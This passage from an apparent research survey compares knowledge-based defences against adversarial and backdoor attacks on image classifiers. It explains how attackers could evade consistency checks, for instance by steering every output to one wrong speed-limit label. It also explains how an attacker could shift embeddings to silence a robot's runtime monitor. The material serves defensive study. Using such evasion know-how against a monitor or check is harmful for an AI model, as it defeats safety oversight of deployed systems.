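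## Comparisons that vary the amount and kind of knowledge

A road-sign system can correct a wrong attribute only if its table of signs is detailed enough to distinguish them, and a table that detailed is useless for anything else. Most defences based on domain knowledge seem to involve a similar tradeoff, because more specific knowledge can rule out more wrong answers but less of it applies to other subjects.

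CARE's word-reading task shows how strong specific knowledge can be. There are about 11.9 million possible five-letter strings, but the task uses only 50 known words, so a list of the 50 words rules out all but about one string in 238,000. Any three letters identify the word, so an attack that changes only one or two letters always produces a string that is not on the list. The list does not help with reading words outside those 50.

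Rules can exclude many combinations and still help little. In the CIFAR-100 test by Melacci and colleagues, the rules permitted only 100 of the 2,000 possible pairs of class and group, but they helped little because attacks often changed both together.

ConceptNet's measure of relatedness covers almost any everyday subject, but it changed Nies's results on street scenes by less than half a point. The geometry in PhyScout works for any moving camera but cannot distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign. These examples fit the tradeoff between generality and protection, but they come from different systems, datasets and attacks. No study described here tested the tradeoff directly by varying how specific the knowledge in one defence is, then measuring both the protection it gives and how much of that protection remains on a new subject.

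### CARE with fewer auxiliary models

Zhang and colleagues tested how the amount of knowledge affects protection. They randomly picked 10, 30, 50 or 70 of CARE's auxiliary models for animal photographs, kept only the rules that involve those models, and retrained the reasoning network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at three radii, with the heaviest noise ($\sigma=1$). The last row gives the best result among the paper's five baselines at each radius.

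| Auxiliary models | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 67.6 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
| 30 | 76.8 | 61.0 | 40.8 |
| 50 | 81.8 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| 70 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 57.8 |
| All | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| Best baseline | 62.2 | 45.4 | 36.0 |

At a radius of 2.0, the full set of models adds 38.2 points to the plain smoothed classifier. Thirty models add 18.0 points, nearly half of that, and ten add 6.4. Going from 70 models to the full set adds only 3.2 points, probably because many attributes overlap. "Swims", "water" and "flippers", for example, describe much the same animals.

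With only ten auxiliary models, CARE beats the plain smoothed classifier at every noise level and radius. The paper claims that it also beats the other baselines, but this is not always true of the strongest ones. With the heaviest noise, CARE with ten models beats them up to a radius of 1.4, but at 2.0 it reaches 29.2% and the strongest baseline reaches 36.0%. With less noise, it falls behind from a radius of 0.6.

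With medium noise ($\sigma=0.5$), even the full set scores below the strongest baseline at the largest radius, 1.6 (34.6% against 40.4%). The main model in this test had only ordinary training on noisy images, whereas the baseline was also trained to give consistent answers under noise. Giving CARE's main model that training too raised the score to 44.0%, so the auxiliary models add to robust training but do not replace it.

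The test also changes several things at once, because each extra attribute adds a network, a set of labels and, on average, about 18 rules. The number of networks alone does not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the ensemble SWEEN from 3 networks to 30, which raised certified accuracy by 1.8 points at a radius of 1.0 with medium noise. Under the same conditions, CARE with 30 auxiliary models was 7.4 points above a single classifier. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the rules is harder, because the only close comparison is with the linear classifier, and some of its figures duplicate another baseline's.

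The extra labels took little work in this case because the dataset assigns attributes to species instead of to individual photographs. Someone only had to fill in a table of 50 animals by 85 attributes. Of its 4,250 entries, 1,562 are "yes", and each of these became a rule. However, a photograph of a fox is labelled "has a tail" even if the tail is out of the frame, so the tail network may learn to recognise certain species instead of tails. It would then be a second animal classifier, possibly with the same weaknesses as the first.

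### The same method on four subjects

CARE's design carried over from photographs to PDF files, but each subject needed new rules and new auxiliary models.

| Subject | Statements | Rules | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 163 | 1,590 | The table of attributes, plus 28 groups from WordNet |
| Words | 180 | 1,050 | The spelling of 50 words |
| Road signs | 32 | 58 | 20 attributes chosen by hand, some adapted from KEMLP |
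| PDF files | 16 | 40 | 14 features chosen by hand |

A larger set of rules does not necessarily take more work to write. A short program could write all 1,050 rules for words, of which 250 specify the letter in each position of a word and 800 identify a word from a particular set of three or more letters. The 58 rules for road signs took more thought, because someone had to work out which attributes belong to only one sign, which belong to several, and which imply others, as "octagon" implies "polygon".

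The rules for PDF files are also less certain than the others. Under one rule, a malicious file contains an entry that triggers an action when someone opens the file. Zhang and colleagues chose such features because they were common in the malicious files they had and rare in the harmless ones. Stop signs are designed to have eight sides, but new malware doesn't have to include that entry, so these rules might fail on a newer collection of PDF files even though the subject is the same.

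CARE's lead over the best baseline without extra labels ranged from 1.1 points on road signs to 48.8 on words, but this difference doesn't show which kind of knowledge works best. The best road-sign baseline already had a certified accuracy of 83.3%, so CARE could gain at most 16.7 points there, whereas the best word baseline had only 24.8%. The tasks also differ in input size, network design and the radius at which the paper compares the systems.

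### Ready-made facts and rules mined from the data

Taking rules from ConceptNet avoids having to write new ones for every subject. For their LOGICDEF system, Yang and colleagues compared 297 ConceptNet rules with rules mined from the system's own training images. The mined rules were about two points better on average across all 150 classes, but results for individual classes varied a lot. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack for the six classes that the paper reports separately.

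| Class | ConceptNet, generated relations | Mined, generated relations | ConceptNet, human relations | Mined, human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 37.2 | 55.6 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Man | 44.2 | 35.7 | 47.2 | 60.6 |
| Tree | 61.6 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| Building | 73.0 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| Sign | 71.1 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Bed | 34.2 | 34.1 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| All 150 classes | 29.5 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 33.6 |

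When a program generated the relations, ConceptNet did clearly better than the mined rules for men, trees and buildings, but much worse for cats. When people supplied the relations, the mined rules did better for every class in the table except trees. So ConceptNet's general facts were competitive for at least some everyday objects in the more realistic setting, where a program generates the relations.

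They were most valuable when training images were scarce. With generated relations, rules mined from 50 examples per class gave an accuracy of 19.5%. With 100 examples the figure was 21.2%, and with 500 it was 24.8%. The ConceptNet rules reached 29.5% without any examples. With human relations, it took 500 examples per class to draw level, at 31.5% against 31.3%. (The paper labels this last series of mined results as ConceptNet, which must be a mistake, since ConceptNet's rules do not depend on the number of examples.)

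LOGICDEF is the best evidence that general knowledge can transfer usefully, and it used the same graph that helped so little in Nies. Nies took from the graph a single number for how closely two concepts are related, while LOGICDEF used particular facts that link an object to its parts, such as "cat has tail". LOGICDEF was also the only one of the two to face attacks, which gave it many more errors to correct.

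Yang and colleagues call this defence zero-shot, but only its rules need no training examples. They fine-tuned the classifier on the target images, used a scene-graph generator already trained on such images, and chose two of the defence's settings on a validation set. The rules cover only facts that connect two of the 150 classes, which gives about two rules per class. Volunteers describe concepts like "cat" and "building", but a factory would probably find fewer useful facts about its own components.

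### Defences with almost no knowledge of objects

Some defences avoid the problem by using features that aren't specific to any subject. *SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds such features to two ordinary image classifiers. SIFT, an algorithm that predates modern neural networks, finds distinctive points in an image, such as corners. In each of 16 cells around a point, it records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. SIFT-Graph adds the point's position, orientation, strength and size, and links each point to its five nearest neighbours. A graph network condenses all this into another 128 numbers, which a final classifier combines with the ordinary network's output.

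The feature extractor needs no changes for a new subject because it detects features such as corners, which trucks and frogs both have. The learned parts do not transfer in the same way, and He and colleagues fine-tuned the system separately for each network and dataset.

SIFT-Graph protects against only very faint changes. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 1.4 of the 255 brightness steps cut a vision transformer's accuracy to 4.1%, and SIFT-Graph raised it to 41.1%. When the attack changed pixels by up to eight steps, a common size in other tests, accuracy with SIFT-Graph was 2.8%. On CIFAR-100, SIFT-Graph lowered the transformer's accuracy from 89.9% to 84.7% on clean images and from 34.7% to 29.3% under the weakest attack.

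The comparison has two weaknesses. The combined systems had extra fine-tuning that the plain ones did not, which may explain some of the change. Standard SIFT software also provides no gradients, so the attack may have worked only through the ordinary network, without targeting the SIFT points. He and colleagues acknowledge that SIFT-Graph does less well against attacks that visibly alter structure and texture, which would include stickers on a stop sign. Its features apply to nearly any image, but they do not connect an octagon with the label "stop".

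In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) transferred a trained attack detector from one neural network to another. Many attack detectors, including SCEME, depend on the internal features of the network they protect, so they stop working when someone replaces that network. GraphRectify takes features from four stages of the network, compresses the features from each stage to 128 numbers, and builds a graph that links similar stages more strongly. It uses this graph to calculate the probability that the image has been attacked. The graph describes how the stages of a network relate to one another on clean and attacked images, and contains no facts about objects.

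When a new network replaces the old one, this graph detector stays fixed. New layers compress the new network's features into vectors $v^{t}$, and a small network $R$ adjusts them using the old network's features for the same image, $v^{s}$:

$$\tilde v = v^{t}+0.1\,\tanh\big(R(v^{t},v^{s})\big)$$

The $\tanh$ function keeps each adjustment below 0.1, so the new features remain the starting point. The disadvantage is that the old network must still run on every image.

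Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three pairs of networks on three datasets of small images, with attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector. The adapted detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector left unadapted. The last score is worse than guessing, which can happen when an attack makes altered images look cleaner than real ones.

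The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | GraphRectify | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.915 | 0.897 |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 0.776 | 0.803 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.938 | 0.819 |

GraphRectify's overall advantage depends on the house-number dataset. Without it, GraphRectify would average 0.846 and training from scratch 0.850. GraphRectify also scored lower than training from scratch when only 1% of the training data was available (0.764 against 0.789), which is disappointing because reuse should help most when data is scarce. Its largest advantage over training from scratch came when the new network had a quite different design (0.850 against 0.781).

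These results concern transfer between networks that classify the same images. They do not show that a detector trained on house numbers would work on road signs, which is the kind of transfer that domain knowledge makes difficult.

### Rules written by a language model

Another approach keeps the specific knowledge but reduces the work of producing it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this. The user describes a rule in ordinary language, such as "the car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear", and lists the concepts involved. The language model translates the description into a logical formula, usually by writing a short program. Other software then compiles the formula into a layer on top of a neural network, and this layer assigns zero probability to every combination of outputs that breaks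 the rule.

To score a formula, Bortolotti and colleagues counted which combinations of true and false statements it allows. With $TP$ as the number that both the generated and the correct formula allow, $FP$ as the number that only the generated one allows, and $FN$ as the number that only the correct one allows, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

A perfect formula scores 1, but a seriously wrong one can score quite well. Suppose the correct rule is "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon" and the model writes the converse, "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". Of the four combinations of "stop sign" and "octagon", two are allowed by both formulas, and each formula allows one more that the other forbids. The converse scores $4/6$, or 0.67, although the two rules catch different attacks.

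On a new benchmark of 18 tasks, gpt-oss-120b did best of eleven models, with an average score of 0.786 and syntax errors in 7.8% of its formulas. The weakest model scored 0.040. On an existing set of logic puzzles, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.963, but it scored 0.324 on harder combinatorial problems, where 18% of its formulas had syntax errors. These averages include output formats that suited the models badly. With the best format and a detailed description, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the correct one. All eleven were open-weight models with at most 117 billion parameters, well below the strongest models of late 2026, so current error rates are probably lower.

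A formula that is too strict can do more damage than one that is too permissive. A permissive formula lets some impossible outputs through, but the neural network can still learn to avoid them. In a route-planning task, a formula that allowed 75% too many combinations lowered the final score by only 0.03. A strict formula makes some correct answers impossible. A small model wrote one that kept 2% of the valid combinations, and the final score fell by 0.11. In a security system, such a rule could make the vision system reject a genuine sign every time.

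The method saves only part of the work, because the user still has to know the facts and list the concepts. When the descriptions were less detailed, the score averaged over all models fell from 0.455 to 0.330. A language model could probably have written KEMLP's 24 rules in seconds, but someone would still have had to train the networks that recognise octagons, arrows and digits. The main experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues measure accuracy on ordinary data and include no attacks, so they show that automatic rules can replace handwritten ones, but not that either kind would resist an attacker.

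### Rules stated with reference images

Training a separate recogniser for every concept may be avoidable too. Vision-language models can do this with a written prompt. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, do it with pictures. The user supplies one or more reference images of a concept, such as a robot's gripper holding an object, and a general pretrained vision model converts them into embeddings $z_g$. The concept counts as present at time $t$ if the embedding of the camera image, $z_t$, is close enough to one of them:

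$$\min_{g}\ \lVert z_t-z_g\rVert\ \leq\ \epsilon$$

Embedding temporal logic combines such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until", so a rule can cover a sequence of events. For example, once the gripper holds an object, it must not drop the object until the gripper reaches the deposit box. In an example from the paper, the robot should never grasp the object, and the reference images show the object not grasped. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, when the gripper has closed around the object and the distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409.

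Adding a new concept therefore requires a few pictures instead of a labelled dataset and a new network. But the choice of pictures affects what the rule means, and closeness in the embedding does not always match the distinction the user has in mind. A picture of a stop sign may be closer to a picture of another sign on the same street than to a picture of a stop sign at night.

Kapoor and colleagues report that, in navigation and robot-manipulation environments, their monitors agreed strongly with monitors that had access to the true state of the scene. They designed the method to catch a robot's mistakes and do not list resistance to attacks among its contributions. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ with conformal prediction, which assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can break that assumption. Attacks on CLIP shift an image's embedding by making small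 changes to its pixels. Pushing a camera image's embedding across the threshold in this way would trigger or silence the alarm without any change in what the robot is doing.

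## Tests against attackers who know about the check

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker targeted the main model and ignored the check. Such attacks are easy for a consistency check to detect, because the attacker does nothing to make the other outputs agree with the false one. An attacker who knew about the octagon rule would also try to fool the octagon detector.

### What each experiment allowed the attacker to do

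An attack described as "white-box" or "black-box" may target only a small part of a defence. The white-box attacks on KEMLP, for example, targeted only the main model. In the black-box tests by Gürel and colleagues, the attacker worked on a copy of either the main model or the whole pipeline. Attacking a copy of the pipeline comes closest to an adaptive attack, since the copy includes the auxiliary models and the rules, but the attack then has to transfer to the real pipeline. No test used full access to the pipeline to attack all 19 models.

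The attacks in LOGICDEF's tests also did not target the bounding boxes or the scene graph, and changing the image could not have altered the relations that human annotators supplied.

| Test | Target of the attack | Not targeted |
|---|---|---|
| KEMLP, white-box | Main model | The 18 auxiliary models |
| KEMLP, black-box | Copy of the main model or of the pipeline | The real pipeline |
| LOGICDEF | Classifier | Boxes and scene graph |
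| Rules in a multi-label classifier (Melacci and colleagues) | Substitute classifier | The rules |
| CARE, main tests | Main model | All auxiliary models |
| CARE, extra test on words | All six models | Agreement between their outputs |

### Attacking one of CARE's models, or all of them

Zhang and colleagues attacked CARE through its main model. They altered each image in 100 small steps to lower that model's average confidence in the true label over 100 noisy copies, then ran the altered image through all the models. On animal photographs, with the heaviest noise and changes of $\ell_2$ size 3.0, CARE labelled 68.6% correctly and the best baseline 31.6%. On road signs, with the lightest noise and changes of $\ell_2$ size 1.8, CARE led by only 0.2 percentage points. The comparison favours CARE because the attack targets the entire plain smoothed classifier but does not target more than 80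 of the other networks in CARE's animal system.

The researchers attribute CARE's results partly to low attack transfer between its models. To measure this, they attacked the main animal model and eleven randomly chosen attribute models in turn, using changes of size 3.0, and ran the altered images through the others. An attack on one model affected only a few of the rest. In a separate example, a stronger attack made the main model label a dolphin as a panda. It also changed the outputs for "spots" and "paws", but those for "flippers", "swims" and "water" did not change, and CARE restored the correct label.

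This gives some support to the assumption that the models err independently, especially since they all share one network design. But the test used attacks on the main model, which are not designed to change attributes such as "flippers", so their failure to do so is weak evidence about an attacker who tries to. The transfer test also covered only 11 of the 85 attribute models, and the researchers did not attack several animal models together.

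The attack on words did target all of CARE's models together, one for the whole word and five for the letters. The table gives accuracy in percent under the heaviest noise, using the best version of CARE in each case.

| Size of change | Certified | All six models attacked | Main model attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69.0 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.0 | 61.4 | 72.6 |
| 1.2 | 18.0 | 46.2 | 63.2 |

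At size 1.2, CARE's accuracy was 17 points lower when the attack targeted all six models than when it targeted only the main one. With the lightest noise the difference was larger, with 52.6% accuracy when all six were attacked and 80.4% when only the main model was. CARE was still much more accurate than a main model without rules, which got at most 11.4% of the jointly attacked images right in the heavy-noise test at size 1.2. One reason is that the attacker has to spread a single small change over six models. With the lightest noise, a plain main model got no images right when it was the only target, but 12% when the attack also targeted the letter models.

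A stronger attack probably exists, because this one only raised the errors of the six models and did not steer them towards another valid word. The certificate covers that stronger attack too. At size 1.2, CARE's accuracy against the best possible attack should therefore lie between 18% and 46%.

The adaptive attack on SCEME evaded its context check in over 80% of attempts in most settings. Yin and colleagues therefore concluded that checking context robustly is still an open problem.

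### A false answer that breaks no rule

If an attacker steers all the outputs towards one consistent wrong answer, a consistency check has nothing to detect. How hard this is depends on how much the true and false labels differ. To have a stop sign classified as a 50 km/h limit, an attack on CARE would have to suppress the octagon and produce a circle, digits and the number 50. German signs for 20 and 50 are both round, with a red border and digits. Only "Digit 20" and "Digit 50" distinguish them among CARE's 20 road-sign attributes, and in KEMLP only the digit reader does.

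Suppose the sign shows 20 and an attack makes KEMLP's main model output 50. As in the stop-sign example, the main model has weight 1 and each digit rule has weight 2. Both labels satisfy the border rules, so those rules cancel out. If the digit reader still reads 20, the label "50" gets 1 from the main model and the label "20" gets 2 from the rule "if the digits are 20, it is a 20 limit". The probability of "20" is then 0.73, so KEMLP corrects the error.

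If the attack also makes the digit reader output 50, the main model and the rule for 50 both support the wrong label:

$$P(50)=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{0}+e^{3}}\approx 0.95$$

The main model alone would have given "50" a probability of 0.73, so the rules made the system more confident in a wrong answer.

More rules about shape, colour or position would not help, because both signs would satisfy them. A map that records the speed limit on each street might help, since a sticker on the sign does not change the map. But the map would also conflict with a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

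### Backdoors with permitted and forbidden targets

In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with another kind of attack, the backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. In these tests, the attacker altered 10% of the training images but could not change the rules.

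The system under attack was built with DeepProbLog, which connects a neural network to a logic program. The network gives a probability to each possible set of concepts $z$ in the image $x$, and the program combines the concepts with any separately supplied facts $c$. The probability of an answer $y$ is the total for all the concepts that lead to it:

$$P(y\mid x,c)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,\mathbb 1[\,z\text{ and }c\text{ imply }y\,]$$

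An answer gets a probability of zero if no concepts imply it. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same image encoder but an ordinary output layer.

In the driving task, the network recognises 21 concepts in a street scene, and the rules derive the car's actions from them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as a range over four types of trigger.

| Action the attacker wants | Plain network | With rules |
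|---|---|---|
| Forward and stop at once | 42.2–99.7 | 0 |
| Stop | 52.3–97.9 | 47.5–98.4 |
| Forward | 51.2–97.9 | 58.5–97.3 |

The zero follows from the formula, because the rules forbid driving forward and stopping at the same time. The network still learned the trigger, as shown by its internal features, where triggered images formed a separate cluster whether or not the attack succeeded. A contradictory command is also of little use to an attacker. Driving forward at a red light is more dangerous, and the rules did not prevent the attack from producing "forward". When any wrong answer counted as a success, attacks succeeded in 43% to 96% of cases with the rules and 44% to 95% without them.

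Rules gave more protection when part of the evidence was out of the attacker's reach. In another task, the system multiplies a handwritten digit by a number that it receives separately. The attacker can make the trigger read as one particular digit but cannot change the other number. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target $y_t$ as the largest share of cases in which a single concept leads to it:

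$$\mathcal R(y_t)=\max_z\sum_c \pi(c)\,\mathbb 1[\,z\text{ and }c\text{ imply }y_t\,]$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of cases in which the separate number is $c$. If the target is 0, reading the digit as 0 always works, so reachability is 1. If the target is 24, reading the digit as 8 works only when the separate number is 3, which is about one case in ten. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is 0. One trigger failed against both systems and is left out of the following figures. Attacks succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of cases for a target of 0, 7% to 10% for 24, and none for 13. Against the plain network, the rates for 13 and 24 were between 60% and 90%.

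In the driving task, all 21 concepts come from the image that contains the trigger, so every permitted action has a reachability of 1. KEMLP and CARE are similar because all their models process the same photograph.

The reachability limit depends on the trigger producing the same concept every time. An attacker who computes a new change for each image could choose the digit to suit the other number. For 24, this would work whenever the other number is 3, 4, 6 or 8, which is four cases out of ten instead of one. Low reachability therefore protects less against adversarial examples than against backdoors.

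### Rules when the attacker can see everything

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested systems that use logical rules against adversarial examples from an attacker with white-box access to the entire system, including the rules. They used Scallop, a programming language that lets gradients pass through logical rules, so the attacker could compute how each pixel affects the final answer. Each system had a counterpart with the same kind of image or sound network but no rules.

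The table gives clean accuracy and the share of it lost to the attack, both in percent. The ranges cover versions that consider different numbers of possible explanations for an answer.

| Task | Clean, plain | Clean, with rules | Lost, plain | Lost, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 28.3 | 96.3–96.8 | 99.1 | 10.4–11.3 |
| Number of 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 |
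| CIFAR-10 objects | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 |
| Leaf species | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 |
| Whether a path connects two dots | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 |

The result for sums is weaker evidence because the plain network had never learned to add five digits. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test, since both systems were almost equally accurate before the attack, and the rules helped a good deal there. They help because the network only has to recognise single digits, not learn the calculation. They do not provide the benefit expected of a consistency check, because any five digits have a sum and so the rules of arithmetic never reject a combination.

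The other tasks are closer to the defences described here. The CIFAR-10 system derives the object from concepts such as "is transportation" and "has wheels", and the leaf system uses shape, margin and texture. On CIFAR-10, the attacks removed nearly all the accuracy, with or without rules. On leaves and spoken words, the systems with rules lost more accuracy than those without. These designs have no main model whose output can be compared with the concepts, so an attacker who changes the concepts also changes the answer.

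The system for connected dots failed for a different reason. It was supposed to locate the dots and the pieces of the path, but Richards and colleagues found that it had learned to switch a single "dot" on and off at a fixed place in the image. This satisfied the rules and gave the right answer about as often as the plain network did. KEMLP and CARE are less exposed to such shortcuts because their designers trained the auxiliary models on labelled attributes. Even so, an "octagon" output protects a stop sign only if that output depends on the sign's octagonal shape.

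### A robust defence or a weak attack?

The patch benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which covers 11 defences and 94,000 images, includes adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a specific defence. One of the defences tested this way, PAD, looks for areas that differ semantically from their surroundings, using Segment Anything, a large general model that outlines objects. Another, SAC, trains a segmentation model to recognise patches. Against ordinary attacks, PAD raised average precision in detecting people from about 31 to 76, and SAC raised it to 61. Adaptive attacks left PAD largely unaffected but easily bypassed SAC.

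Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of Segment Anything and to PAD's reliance on semantic differences, which make it hard to optimise an attack by following gradients. But a better attack than theirs might not need those gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on gradients being hard to use, and their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Until someone attacks PAD with similar methods, its result is only weak evidence that checking meaning is robust.

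In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues make a better argument for two defences that don't use meaning. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the object detector, and Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of visual disorder. They say that a patch that suppresses these signs to avoid detection also becomes less effective as an attack.

The same might be true of patches that fit their surroundings. The benchmark includes two kinds of patch designed to look natural. Without a defence, average precision was 71 and 73 against these patches, compared with 34 to 44 against three less natural kinds. PAD raised precision for the natural patches to 85 and 83, while SAC made almost no difference. If looking natural always weakened a patch this much, a semantic defence would be useful even when the attacker evaded it. But nobody had designed these patches to evade PAD, and a patch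 made for that purpose might lose less of its strength.

PAD also has practical problems. It takes about 30 seconds per image, and on photographs of printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

### Why detection is not an easy way out

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, against a determined attacker, detecting an adversarial input is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems.

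A classifier with a check is robust on an image $x$ up to a distance $\epsilon$ if the classifier labels $x$ correctly without an alarm, and any image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ either gets the same label or raises an alarm. If an attacker moves such an $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, a defender can recover the label by searching all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that raises no alarm and outputting that image's label.

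The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is among those images. It also never returns a wrong label. Any image $x'$ that it considers satisfies

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\ \leq\ \lVert x'-\hat x\rVert+\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\ \leq\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so it either raises an alarm or has the correct label. A robust alarm for changes of up to 8 brightness steps therefore implies a classifier that labels the same images correctly under changes of up to 4 steps.

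This search is too large to run in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and even if each could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be $3^{150{,}528}$ images to try. But the proof is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 13 attack detectors and found that the reported results for 11 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known. It is much more likely that the tests had used weak attacks.

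The proof makes no assumption about how the check works, so it also applies to rules and knowledge graphs. A context check that caught almost every small digital attack would contain nearly enough information to undo attacks half that size. The argument is looser for stickers because it needs a distance measure in which two half-sized changes add up to one full-sized change, and two small patches in different corners of an image do not make one larger patch.

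Domain knowledge can still help if it makes recognition easier, for example by adding a feature that is hard to fake. But such a feature would help to correct labels as well as to raise alarms. If no attack could fool a digit reader, it would reliably show when the main model had labelled a 20 sign as 50, and its reading would also be the correct label.
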